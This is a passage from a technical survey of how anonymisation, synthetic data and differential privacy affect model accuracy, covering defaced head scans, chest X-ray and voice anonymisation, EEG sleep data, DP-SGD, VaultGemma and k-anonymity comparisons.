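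Researchers developed these programs for brain studies, and the brain lies some distance from the face. Radiotherapy for head and neck cancer is a harder case because doctors have to outline nearby organs to protect them from radiation. Sahlsten and colleagues tested eight programs on MRI scans of 55 patients. Each scan came with outlines of two kinds of salivary gland and two levels of neck lymph nodes on each side of the body. Five programs failed on every scan, and the other three on 18% to 29%.

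All three of those programs worked on 29 patients. The researchers used these patients to train and test a network that outlines the structures, rotating the patients so that each was in the test set once. The table shows the overlap between the network's outlines and the experts', measured by the Dice coefficient (the F1 score applied to voxels) and multiplied by 100.

| Program | Trained and tested on raw | Trained and tested on defaced | Trained on defaced, tested on raw | Matched loss | Mismatch loss | Total loss |
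|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mask_face | 76.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 2.7 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| fsl_deface | 76.0 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| pydeface | 76.0 | 65.3 | 44.9 | 10.7 | 20.4 | 31.1 |

The raw test is the relevant one for a hospital that trains on shared, defaced scans, because the hospital has complete scans of its own patients. With both mask_face and fsl_deface, the overlap fell significantly for the right-hand lymph nodes at both levels. It also fell significantly with mask_face for both submandibular glands, which lie under the jaw, and with fsl_deface for both parotid glands, which lie in front of the ears.

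With pydeface, every structure lost accuracy. The program completely removed the left level III lymph nodes, which lie in the middle of the neck, in 45 of the 55 patients, and the right ones in 44. A network trained on these scans had almost no examples of the nodes, and it marked no voxels as level III nodes on raw scans. The matched test misses much of this failure because it covers only the 169 of 232 structures that were available in the defaced scans. The split between matched and mismatch loss for pydeface is therefore only approximate.

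Defacing lowered scores more when the researchers applied it only to the test scans. A network trained on raw scans scored 67.3 on scans defaced with mask_face and 69.3 with fsl_deface. Training on defaced scans raised both scores to 73.3.

The losses of about two points may still matter, since small changes to an outline can alter the radiation dose, but Sahlsten and colleagues did not test treatment plans. Their comparison also leaves out the effect of losing patients to defacing. They trained the raw-scan network on the same 29 patients as the others, although a hospital with raw data could have used all 55.

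The programs did even worse on CT scans of 224 other patients. The most successful, pydeface, removed the face in 102 of them but preserved only the brain. One likely reason is that the programs are designed for scans of the whole head, while scans for this kind of cancer mostly show the mouth and neck. A template made for such scans would probably reduce the loss.

### Chest X-rays

Removing the patient's name from a chest X-ray does not anonymise it. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two X-rays show the same patient. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 people, and achieved an AUC of 0.994. One version of the network recognised 97% of pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart. New diseases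 hardly affected the results, probably because the network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs. Anyone with a named X-ray could use such a network to search a public collection for other images of that person and read the diagnoses listed with them.

To prevent this, a hospital has to alter the anatomy in the image or release generated X-rays instead. *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes the same team's program for altering images, PriCheXy-Net, which warps each X-ray slightly by shifting its pixels. Two other networks guide its training. One detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and penalises warps that hide them. The other matches X-rays of the same patient and penalises warps that leave the patient recognisable.

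The strongest warp lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.805 to 0.762 and the AUC for matching patients from 0.818 to 0.577. Pixelating the images and adding random noise lowered the diagnostic AUC to between 0.500 and 0.529, which is close to chance. The diagnostic network was trained on raw X-rays and tested on altered ones, so these figures don't measure the loss from training on altered images.

Paul and colleagues measured that loss in 2026 by altering the X-rays of 7,588 patients, training a diagnostic network on the altered images and testing it on raw X-rays of 4,707 other patients. Their own program, LAPIS, compresses each image into a numerical code, replaces the part trained to hold the patient's identity with a blend from two other people, and turns the code back into an image. The last column of the table shows how well the best of three attackers could match an altered X-ray to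 another X-ray of the same patient.

| Training images | Diagnostic AUC on raw X-rays | Loss in points | AUC for matching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.812 | – | 0.974 |
| Compressed and restored, identity unchanged | 0.798 | 1.4 | 0.961 |
| LAPIS | 0.786 | 2.6 | 0.791 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.768 | 4.4 | 0.826 |
| Random noise added to the code | 0.741 | 7.1 | 0.897 |

Paul and colleagues report a loss of 1.2 points for LAPIS compared with images that have been compressed and restored. For a hospital choosing between raw and altered images, the loss is 2.6 points, or about a twelfth of the raw model's lead over guessing. Compression alone accounts for more than half of the 2.6-point loss.

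The loss also varied between diseases. Replacing the identity part lowered the AUC for emphysema by 3.4 points, on top of any loss from compression. Emphysema appears as a faint change in texture across the lung, and Paul and colleagues suspect that the smooth changes LAPIS makes to an image interfere with this texture. The drop for hernia was larger, at 4.3 points, but the test set had only 28 patients with a hernia, so that figure could be due to chance.

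Random noise caused the largest loss in the table and gave the least protection of the three treatments. Noise affects the whole code, whereas LAPIS and PriCheXy-Net target what identifies the patient. An attacker who has the original images can match them to the altered ones by simple comparison for 35% of images treated with LAPIS and 22% of those treated with PriCheXy-Net, but PriCheXy-Net changes the shape of the anatomy more.

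PriCheXy-Net also protects patients less well here than in the 2022 test, where the AUC for matching was 0.577. Paul and colleagues attribute the gap to the two tests measuring different things. Another likely reason is that the earlier attacker was trained on only 10,000 pairs of images. In Packhäuser and colleagues' study of raw X-rays, the AUC rose from 0.861 with 100,000 training pairs to 0.990 with 800,000.

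### Words and emotions in anonymised speech

Most voice anonymisation programs use voice conversion. They extract separate descriptions of the words, the pitch and the speaker's voice, replace the description of the voice with that of another real or artificial speaker, and generate new speech from the result. Another method transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the text. If someone says "I'm fine" in a flat, tired voice, voice conversion may preserve the tiredness, but transcription loses it because it keeps only the words.

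The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020, compares such programs on the same recordings. It measures how well they preserve the words by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It measures how well they preserve emotion by the share of recordings whose emotion is recognised correctly, averaged over anger, happiness, sadness and a neutral state, so guessing scores 25%. It measures privacy by an attacker's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the attacker wrongly matches different speakers as often as it fails to match the same speaker. Guessing gives 50%.

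The table shows results from the 2024 challenge, which Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*.

| Speech | Word error rate | Emotions recognised | Attacker's equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.85% | 71% | 4.6% |
| Voice conversion with added emotion features | 2.37% | 61% | 34.5% |
| Random choice between conversion and transcript for each recording | 3.2% | 47% | 41.3% |
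| Transcript read by a synthetic voice | 3.75% | 30.6% | 49.5% |

The transcript method adds about two word errors per hundred words, but the emotion recogniser loses nearly all its ability to detect emotions and almost never recognises sadness. A company could use the method to transcribe its customers' calls with little loss of accuracy, but not to detect which customers are angry. However, the word error rates come from clean recordings of English audiobooks, and Tomashenko and colleagues cite work in which anonymising noisy, spontaneous speech distorted the words.

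All these scores come from recognisers trained on raw speech and tested on anonymised speech, as happens when users disguise their voices before using an existing service. A recogniser trained on anonymised speech would probably do better on it. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports that retraining reduced the loss of accuracy, and *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) says that it lowered the word error rate significantly. However, *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (2026) points out that a service that trains its model on anonymised speech is then tied to one anonymisation program.

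*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, sets out an English track that again used recognisers trained on raw speech. Kim and colleagues report word error rates of 4.2% to 9.4% for four reference programs carried over from 2024, compared with 1.8% for raw speech. Their own program, which can anonymise live speech with a half-second delay, reached 4.3%.

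The main change in 2026 was a stronger attacker, trained on thousands of hours of converted speech. One reference program's equal error rate fell from 34% in 2024 to 18.6% in 2026, although part of the drop may come from adding pairs of speakers of different genders to the test. In another competition, stronger attackers had already lowered the rates of the best 2024 programs from over 40% to below 30%. The table therefore overstates the protection these programs provide, including the one with a rate of 41.3%.

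A high word error rate does not guarantee privacy either. The reference program with the highest word error rate, 9.4%, had an equal error rate of only 4.0% in 2026, so it offered practically no protection. It shifts the resonances of the voice with a fixed formula, not a neural network.

### Stress in air traffic controllers' voices

Air traffic controllers' stress can be heard in their voices, but privacy law restricts the use of their recordings. In *Less Stress, More Privacy* (July 2025), Viswanathan, Blatt and colleagues tested whether networks can detect stress in anonymised speech. Their program anonymises a recording by stretching it and then speeding it up to its original length, which changes the pitch and resonances of the voice.

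They used two datasets. SUSAS is a public collection of 5,041 speech recordings in various styles, divided almost equally between stress and no stress. The other comes from a simulation with four controllers, who rated their workload every five minutes. It has 60 recordings with stress and 678 without.

The study's main figures come from matched tests. On SUSAS, the best accuracy fell 0.8 points, from 94.4% with raw speech to 93.6% with anonymised speech. For the controllers, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 80.1%. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that anonymisation is no obstacle to detecting stress.

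They also ran mismatched tests on SUSAS, and the results were different. The next table shows the accuracy of one network design with two ways of preparing the sound. A spectrogram records the strength of each frequency over time, and the compressed version summarises the spectrogram in fewer numbers.

| Input | Trained and tested on raw | Trained and tested on anonymised | Trained on anonymised, tested on raw | Matched loss | Mismatch loss | Total loss |
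|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed spectrogram | 93.9% | 91.9% | 80.6% | 2.0 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Full spectrogram | 93.0% | 93.6% | 78.7% | −0.6 | 14.9 | 14.3 |

The networks trained on anonymised recordings lost 13 to 14 points when tested on raw speech, almost a third of their lead over guessing. One probable reason is that stress and the anonymisation program both change the pitch of a voice. An airport that trains on anonymised recordings should therefore anonymise live speech with the same program. Networks trained on raw speech scored 80.1% and 75.7% on anonymised speech.

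The gain for the controllers is weak evidence that anonymisation helps. Accuracy varied by three to four points between training runs, and the 132 stress examples in the test set consisted of 12 original recordings and altered copies of them. The result also depended on how the researchers prepared the sound. Anonymisation raised the accuracy of all three network designs by 4.5 to 8.5 points with full spectrograms, but with compressed ones it lowered the accuracy of two designs and barely changed that of the third.

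Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that anonymisation added variation to a small dataset. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they trained a network on SUSAS and tested it on raw controller speech, it scored 50.2% with raw training recordings and 64.8% with anonymised ones. With full spectrograms, though, the gain was only about one point.

The study did not test privacy but relies on an earlier result, in which the program reached an equal error rate above 40% against an attacker who did not know the speech had been altered. In the 2020 challenge, many programs exceeded 50% against such an attacker, but the best reached only 16% to 26% against one trained on anonymised speech.

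### Sleep recordings and a newly trained attacker

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use it to divide a night into waking, REM sleep and three stages of non-REM sleep, a task that neural networks can automate. The same signals can also identify a person. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the identifying information from recordings of 35 people, made in their homes and taken from the public Sleep-EDF collection.

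The researchers trained a network to rewrite each recording, using two other networks as fixed judges, one that recognises sleep stages and one that identifies people. Training minimises

L = 2000 × (staging error) − 25 × (identification error) + (change in the signal)

L is low when the staging network does well, the identification network does badly and the new signal resembles the old one. The weights determine how much each of the three counts.

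| Test | Sleep staging accuracy | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on raw | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Trained on raw, tested on anonymised | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Trained and tested on anonymised | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The rewriting in the second row mostly hid people from one particular identification network, and much of the identifying information remained in the recordings. That network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which is 1 in 35, or 0.029, while staging accuracy fell by two points. But a new network trained on the anonymised recordings identified people correctly 65% of the time, about 22 times as often as guessing.

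The matched loss of one point is therefore small partly because the anonymisation is weak. With a different staging network as the judge, a new attacker still reached 0.62. Such an attacker needs anonymised recordings labelled with people's identities, which anyone with the rewriting program could produce from raw recordings of those people. The attacker may have used noise from the device or the home as well as brain activity, since Fuhrmeister and colleagues mention that such noise could make some people easier to identify.

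In the matched test, overall accuracy fell by one point, but the F1 score for REM sleep fell by eight, from 0.75 to 0.67. The score for one of the more common stages rose from 0.77 to 0.82. The study did not test the newly trained staging network on raw recordings, so any loss from a mismatch between training and test data would be additional.

Some of the 35 people were much easier to identify than others, and those who were easier to identify shared no obvious physical trait. Fuhrmeister and colleagues suggest finding such people and suppressing their recordings before publishing the data.

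## What synthetic data and differential privacy cost by comparison

Synthetic data and differential privacy both avoid coarsening or masking people's records. With synthetic data, a program learns the patterns in the raw data and generates artificial records, and the model trains on those. With differential privacy, the model trains on the raw data, but the training procedure limits how much any one person can influence the result. The two studies of synthetic data described here mostly found accuracy losses of two to four points. Losses from differential privacy range from less than one point, for a chest X-ray model pretrained on public images, to more than 20 points, for a language model trained privately from the start.

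### Training on synthetic data

To make synthetic data, a data holder fits a generator to the raw data and samples new records from it. Researchers then train the model on these records and test it on real ones. One kind of generator is a Bayesian network, which represents how the values in each column depend on a few other columns. Another is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces records and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

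The model can learn only the patterns that the generator has captured. The disease in the earlier example is common in younger men and older women and rare in everyone else. If the generator is a Bayesian network in which each column can depend on only one other, it finds no link between the disease and either age or sex alone. It then assigns the disease at random, and a model trained on its records scores 50% instead of 80%. Letting each column depend on two others fixes this, but a pattern that involves three others would still be lost. Allowing many columns splits the data into so many combinations that some contain a single person. The generator then either misses that person's rare pattern, which lowers accuracy, or reproduces it, which weakens privacy.

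In their 2023 comparison with k-anonymity, de Reus and colleagues generated synthetic data using a Bayesian network in which each column could depend on two others. On the Adult census data, the neural network, logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier each lost 1.8 points of accuracy. Because such different models lost the same amount, the generator had probably dropped information that all three used. k-anonymity reduced accuracy by at most 0.9 points on the same data, and producing the k-anonymous table took about a quarter of the energy needed to generate the synthetic data.

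In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues (2022) trained two GANs on 5,556 real knee X-rays to generate synthetic ones. One GAN was trained on knees with little or no osteoarthritis and the other on knees with mild to severe disease. A network trained on 200 real images to tell the two groups apart was 71.2% accurate on real X-rays. Training it on 200 synthetic images instead reduced its accuracy to 67.4%, a loss of 3.8 percentage points.

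The test set had only 132 images, so the loss amounts to five X-rays and could be due to chance. The comparison also favours synthetic data, because the GANs had learned from 5,556 real images while the network trained on real data had only 200. A hospital with all 5,556 images could train its network on them directly and would probably get better results, so switching to synthetic images probably loses more accuracy than this comparison shows. The synthetic images may also lack unusual cases, because the researchers removed X-rays with surgical implants before training the GANs. However, they chose a simple type of GAN and say that more advanced generators might do better.

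Synthetic images were more useful as a supplement. Adding 400 of them to the 200 real ones raised accuracy to 75.8%, but this does not protect the privacy of the people in the real images.

### Is synthetic data anonymous?

Fifteen medical experts could tell Prezja and colleagues' synthetic X-rays from real ones only 61% of the time. This shows the images are realistic, but a generator could produce equally realistic images by copying its training data.

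*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, January 2026) argues that generating synthetic records is not enough to make data anonymous, because generators can memorise people's records and reproduce them exactly or nearly so. Many companies also let customers query the generator, which gives an attacker an unlimited supply of records to analyse. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore want claims of anonymity to be based on attacks against the generator, which test whether someone can single a person out, find out whether that person's record was in the training data, or infer an unknown attribute.

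About half of the leading vendors instead rely only on similarity tests. A typical test measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real training record, then checks that synthetic records are no closer to the training data than other real records are. It usually compares the averages or 5th percentiles of these distances, so it can miss a few people who are badly exposed. For example, if ten of 1,000 synthetic records are near-copies of real patients, they barely change the 5th percentile, which is roughly the 50th smallest distance. Counting exact copies, another common test, would miss them too.

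Ganev and De Cristofaro consider differential privacy a sounder basis. If a data holder trains the generator with differential privacy, anyone can draw any number of records from it without weakening the guarantee. A model trained on those records loses accuracy from both the generator's mistakes and the noise added for privacy. De Reus and colleagues switched differential privacy off, so the 1.8-point loss they measured is for synthetic data without this guarantee.

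### How differentially private training works

Suppose someone runs a training procedure on two datasets that are identical except for one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

P(model in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the person) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. δ is a small allowance for failure, usually less than one divided by the number of records. With ε = 1, one person can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000.

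Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a change in each of the network's parameters would affect the error. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The private version, DP-SGD, changes the averaging. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, give the rule, which in slightly different notation is

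new parameters = old parameters − η × (1/b) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

Here η is the step size, b is the number of examples in the batch, and C is the clipping limit. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, and one of length 4 shrinks to length 1, so no single example can move the sum by more than C. The noise is a random number for each parameter, with standard deviation z × C, where z is the noise multiplier.

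Accuracy falls because clipping reduces the influence of the examples the network could learn most from, and because the noise pushes each training step in a random direction. Each step also weakens the privacy guarantee, so training may have to stop early.

The program adds the noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size b, so the noise in the average gradient is zC/b for each parameter. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network with 431,000 parameters on batches of 256, with z = 0.8 and a clipping limit of C = 1. The noise was 0.003 per parameter, but its length over all the parameters was about 0.8 × √431,000 / 256, or 2.1, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Such a network can still learn because the noise partly cancels out over many steps, but larger batches make learning much easier. VaultGemma, a private language model that Google released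 in 2025, has about a billion parameters and used batches of about 518,000 examples with z = 0.61. By the same calculation, the length of its noise was about 4% of the clipping limit.

Larger batches are not free, since each person's data then enters the training more often. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give a rough rule for the privacy cost:

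ε ≈ b × √T / (z × N)

T is the number of steps and N is the number of people in the dataset. Rearranging the formula gives a noise per example, z/b, of about √T / (ε × N), which doesn't depend on the batch size. For a given ε, doubling the number of people halves the noise, as does cutting the number of steps to a quarter. The rule is too crude for small batches, where z is already near the lowest value that keeps ε acceptable, so a larger batch does reduce the noise. Beyond a certain batch size, only more people, fewer steps or a larger ε will reduce it further.

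### Fine-tuning on private images

Pretraining helps with differentially private training, as it does with anonymised data. Berrada and colleagues pretrained image networks on public or non-sensitive pictures and then fine-tuned them with DP-SGD.

| Private data and score | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert chest X-rays, AUC | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, AUC | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |
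| ImageNet photographs, accuracy | 89.9% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Places-365 scenes, accuracy | 60.8% | 58.2% | – |

At ε = 8, the losses are between 0.7 and 2.6 points. The X-ray results are the most informative because the public pictures showed everyday objects, which look nothing like X-rays. For the other two rows, the researchers pretrained on four billion internet pictures from a private Google collection. When they used 14 million public pictures instead, accuracy with differential privacy on Places-365 was 56.6%.

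Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, explain why results like these are hard to compare. Studies use very different public data, and there is no agreed way to decide whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better than 95% at ε = 2. Some models can classify pictures without training on the private data, which amounts to ε = 0. If such a model scores 85%, a model trained on the private data with differential privacy that scores 84% has gained no accuracy from that data. Mokhtari and colleagues propose fixed values of ε, fixed sets of public data, and tests on chest X-rays and retinal scans, where privacy matters more than it does for pictures of cars and dogs.

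The choice of public data can matter more than the amount of private data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses some of the private data to choose the mix of public datasets for pretraining. In tests on the Enron emails, this helped more than keeping those records for fine-tuning.

### Language models trained privately from the start

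A language model learns mostly during pretraining, so private fine-tuning leaves most of its training data unprotected. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied what private pretraining would require. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, then used the results to predict the error for other combinations of model size, batch size, number of steps and ε.

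McKenna and colleagues found that the best size for a private model is usually at least ten times smaller than for an ordinary one. With 10^22 arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A larger private model would leave too little computing power for the huge batches needed to limit the noise. Extra computing power also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, this happens at about 10^20 operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Improving the model further requires data from more people or a larger ε, which means weaker privacy. They estimate that training a private model with a billion parameters efficiently could take data from a billion people at ε of about 10.

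Google's researchers built on this work to train VaultGemma with an ε of at most 2. The first four rows of the table show benchmark scores, in per cent, from *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia. Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 are Google models trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 XL is an OpenAI model from 2019.

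| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | – | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | – | 47.9 |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | – |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | – | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
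| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |

VaultGemma scored about 20 points below Gemma 3 on the science questions and 28.5 points below it on trivia. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, which is a newer design with a different training recipe. Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is twice as large. VaultGemma trails both models by about 11 points in articles on science, so the loss there is probably real and large.

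Models trained with DP-SGD have particular trouble learning facts, because many facts appear only a few times in the training data and DP-SGD limits what a model can learn from a few examples. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capital of an invented country. Without noise, the pretrained version learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances.

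Private fine-tuning had a similar effect on real text. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining. In articles the model then wrote on AI topics, the share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without privacy, but only to 33.8% at ε = 16. At ε = 8 it was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing about these topics, though it kept its knowledge from pretraining. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, did not reveal the problem, because the private models often predicted the next word better while getting more facts wrong.

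VaultGemma does offer more privacy in return. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them with the original text. They found no memorised passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. But the differential privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, so someone whose details appear in a hundred web pages has much weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests.

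### Larger losses for small groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that differential privacy can reduce accuracy far more for small groups than for large ones. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify handwritten digits and reduced the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With differential privacy at an ε of about 6, it classified 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s correctly.

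A random batch of 256 contained two or three 8s, compared with about 28 examples of a common digit. The network makes more mistakes on the 8s, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them the most. After clipping, the 8s add at most two or three to the sum of gradients, while the 28 examples of a common digit can add up to 28. The noise is the same for both. Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, so each did much less damage by itself than the two did together.

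The same study found larger losses for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for African-American English in sentiment analysis of tweets. Each group made up less than 2% of the training data.

Later findings differ on how general the problem is. In 2023, Berrada and colleagues found that gaps between age, sex and race groups were not systematically larger in their private X-ray models than in ordinary models. De Oliveira and colleagues suggested that year that the gaps arise mainly when researchers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training, such as the step size, instead of tuning them for DP-SGD.

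Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested that explanation on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. With reused settings, private training widened the accuracy gap between two groups on four of them: Adult, criminal defendants' records, celebrity faces and handwritten digits. Tuning the settings raised overall accuracy on all six datasets. It also narrowed the gap on Adult and removed the increase in the gap on the defendants' records, but did not help with the faces or digits. Tuning reveals a little more about the data, because each trial run uses people's records.

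The studies probably disagree partly because they used different models. Demelius and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, while Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained ones that lost little accuracy overall, which left little room for unequal losses between groups. Pretraining doesn't guarantee equal losses, though, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face network was pretrained too. The choice of metric also matters. Berrada and colleagues compared AUC, and Demelius and colleagues show that private training can widen the accuracy gap between two groups without widening the AUC gap, or the reverse.

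### k-anonymity and differential privacy on the same data

In 2020, Goldsteen and colleagues trained models with both kinds of protection and tested them on raw data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Raw training data | k-anonymity | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 83 | 83 at k = 50; 81 at k = 100 | 81 at ε = 10; 79 at ε = 1 |
| Adult, neural network | 89 | 82 at k = 25; 81 at k = 50 | 83 at ε = 2.1 |
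| Loan, random forest | 92 | 92 at k = 100 | 81 at ε = 10; 80 at ε = 1 |
| Loan, neural network | 95 | 92 at k = 200 | 87 at ε = 3.1 |
| Purchase100 | 66 | 24 at k = 2 | 42 |

The k-anonymised network was five points more accurate than the one trained with DP-SGD on Loan, but 18 points less accurate on Purchase100. This fits how the methods work, since the loss from k-anonymity grows with the number of quasi-identifiers, and Loan had only 18, compared with the 600 products in Purchase100. DP-SGD adds noise instead of making shoppers look alike. The noise depends on the number of people, the number of training steps and the size of the network, so extra columns reduce accuracy much less.

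The Loan results probably overstate how much differential privacy reduces accuracy today. Goldsteen and colleagues chose a fairly large network to make their attacks easier, and private training adds more total noise to a larger network. Researchers have since learned to use much larger batches and tune the settings for private training. The private random forest also used a different algorithm from the ordinary one. Its accuracy on Loan hardly changed between ε = 10 and ε = 1, which suggests that the different algorithm caused much of the 11-point loss.

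To check that the protection was similar, Goldsteen and colleagues ran their membership inference attack on both kinds of model. The attack did no better than guessing against the protected neural networks on Adult and Loan, whichever method they had used. But it was right only 53% and 54% of the time against the unprotected networks, so it was too weak to show which method protects better.

### Why k and epsilon are not on one scale

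k describes a table, while ε describes a procedure. Suppose the clinic's anonymisation program always chooses the same bands for the same patients. With 91-year-old Farid in the data, the older patients' age band is 50–99, and without him it is 50–59. Anyone who knows the other patients can tell from the published table that someone much older is in it. The wide band appears with certainty if Farid is included and never if he is not, so no finite ε describes this program, however large k is.

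Differential privacy does not put people into groups, but Berrada and colleagues offer an interpretation of it that looks similar to k. At ε = 8, an attacker who has narrowed a person's identity down to 18 equally likely candidates has at most a 50% chance of picking the right one. This is not equivalent to k = 18, which in a correctly anonymised table limits the chance of picking the right record to 1 in 18, or 5.6%. k-anonymity looks stricter on that measure, but its limit holds only if the attacker knows nothing beyond the quasi-identifiers. The limit from differential privacy holds whatever the attacker knows, and it covers the whole record, including the diagnosis.

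ε is also a worst-case limit, and actual leakage may be much lower. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* reports an audit of 14 tasks with a guaranteed ε of 1, in which the leakage the audit could demonstrate never exceeded 0.131. A stronger attack might reveal more. Two values of ε may not even be comparable with each other, because one study may protect everything a person contributed and another only a single passage of text.

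The two methods also protect people at different stages. A hospital can send a k-anonymised table to an outside company, which can then train any model on it. DP-SGD needs the raw records during training, so the hospital has to train the model itself or trust the company with its patients' data.

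## Ways to anonymise data that preserve more accuracy

General-purpose k-anonymity algorithms lose accuracy partly because they decide what to coarsen without using the label. An algorithm that uses the label can keep the details a model needs and remove others. This usually preserves more accuracy at the same k, but someone first has to analyse the raw data, and the anonymised data may suit only one task.

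### Groups that share a label

*Transforming Data to Satisfy Privacy Constraints* (Iyengar, 2002) proposed choosing the coarsening for a stated use, such as training a classifier. The classification metric described earlier scores each coarsening for this purpose. A table with several columns allows far too many coarsenings to try them all, so Iyengar used a genetic algorithm. This starts with a random set of candidates, keeps those that score best, combines parts of them, makes small random changes and repeats. Fung, Wang and Yu (2007), in *Anonymizing Classification Data for Privacy Preservation*, also designed k-anonymisation for classifiers, whereas earlier work had minimised a general measure of distortion.

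LeFevre and colleagues (2008) replaced Mondrian's median cuts with cuts chosen to leave the least uncertainty about the label while keeping at least k records on each side. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone in a group has the same label and 1 bit if two labels are equally common.

For the clinic's six patients and k = 2, the median cut by age leaves a two-to-one mix of diagnoses on each side, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. A cut between the ages of 38 and 52 puts the two youngest patients, who both have asthma, on one side (0 bits) and David with three diabetes patients on the other (0.81 bits). The average weighted by group size is 0.54 bits, so the algorithm chooses this cut. A second cut can split the older patients into two pairs, Carla with David and Elif with Farid, which lowers the average to 0.33 bits. Each of the three groups then has the two patients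 that k = 2 requires, and a model can be right about five of the six patients.

These methods, like Goldsteen and colleagues' anonymiser, need the complete raw table, including the labels. They account only for the size of each group, not for what the group reveals about its members.

### Asking only for broad answers

In 2023, Staab and colleagues proposed a scheme in which an organisation collects full records from a small sample of people and only broad answers from everyone else. An algorithm called Privacy-aware Tree uses the sample to choose a fixed set of broad answers for each question on a form.

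The algorithm builds a decision tree on the sample. An ordinary tree looks for cuts that separate the labels. This one also favours groups whose members differ in their personal attributes, so that belonging to a group reveals little about anyone. It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the group give different values. If M is this impurity, scaled to run from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly mixed), the tree minimises

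cost = (1 − α) × M(label) + α × (1 − average M of the personal attributes)

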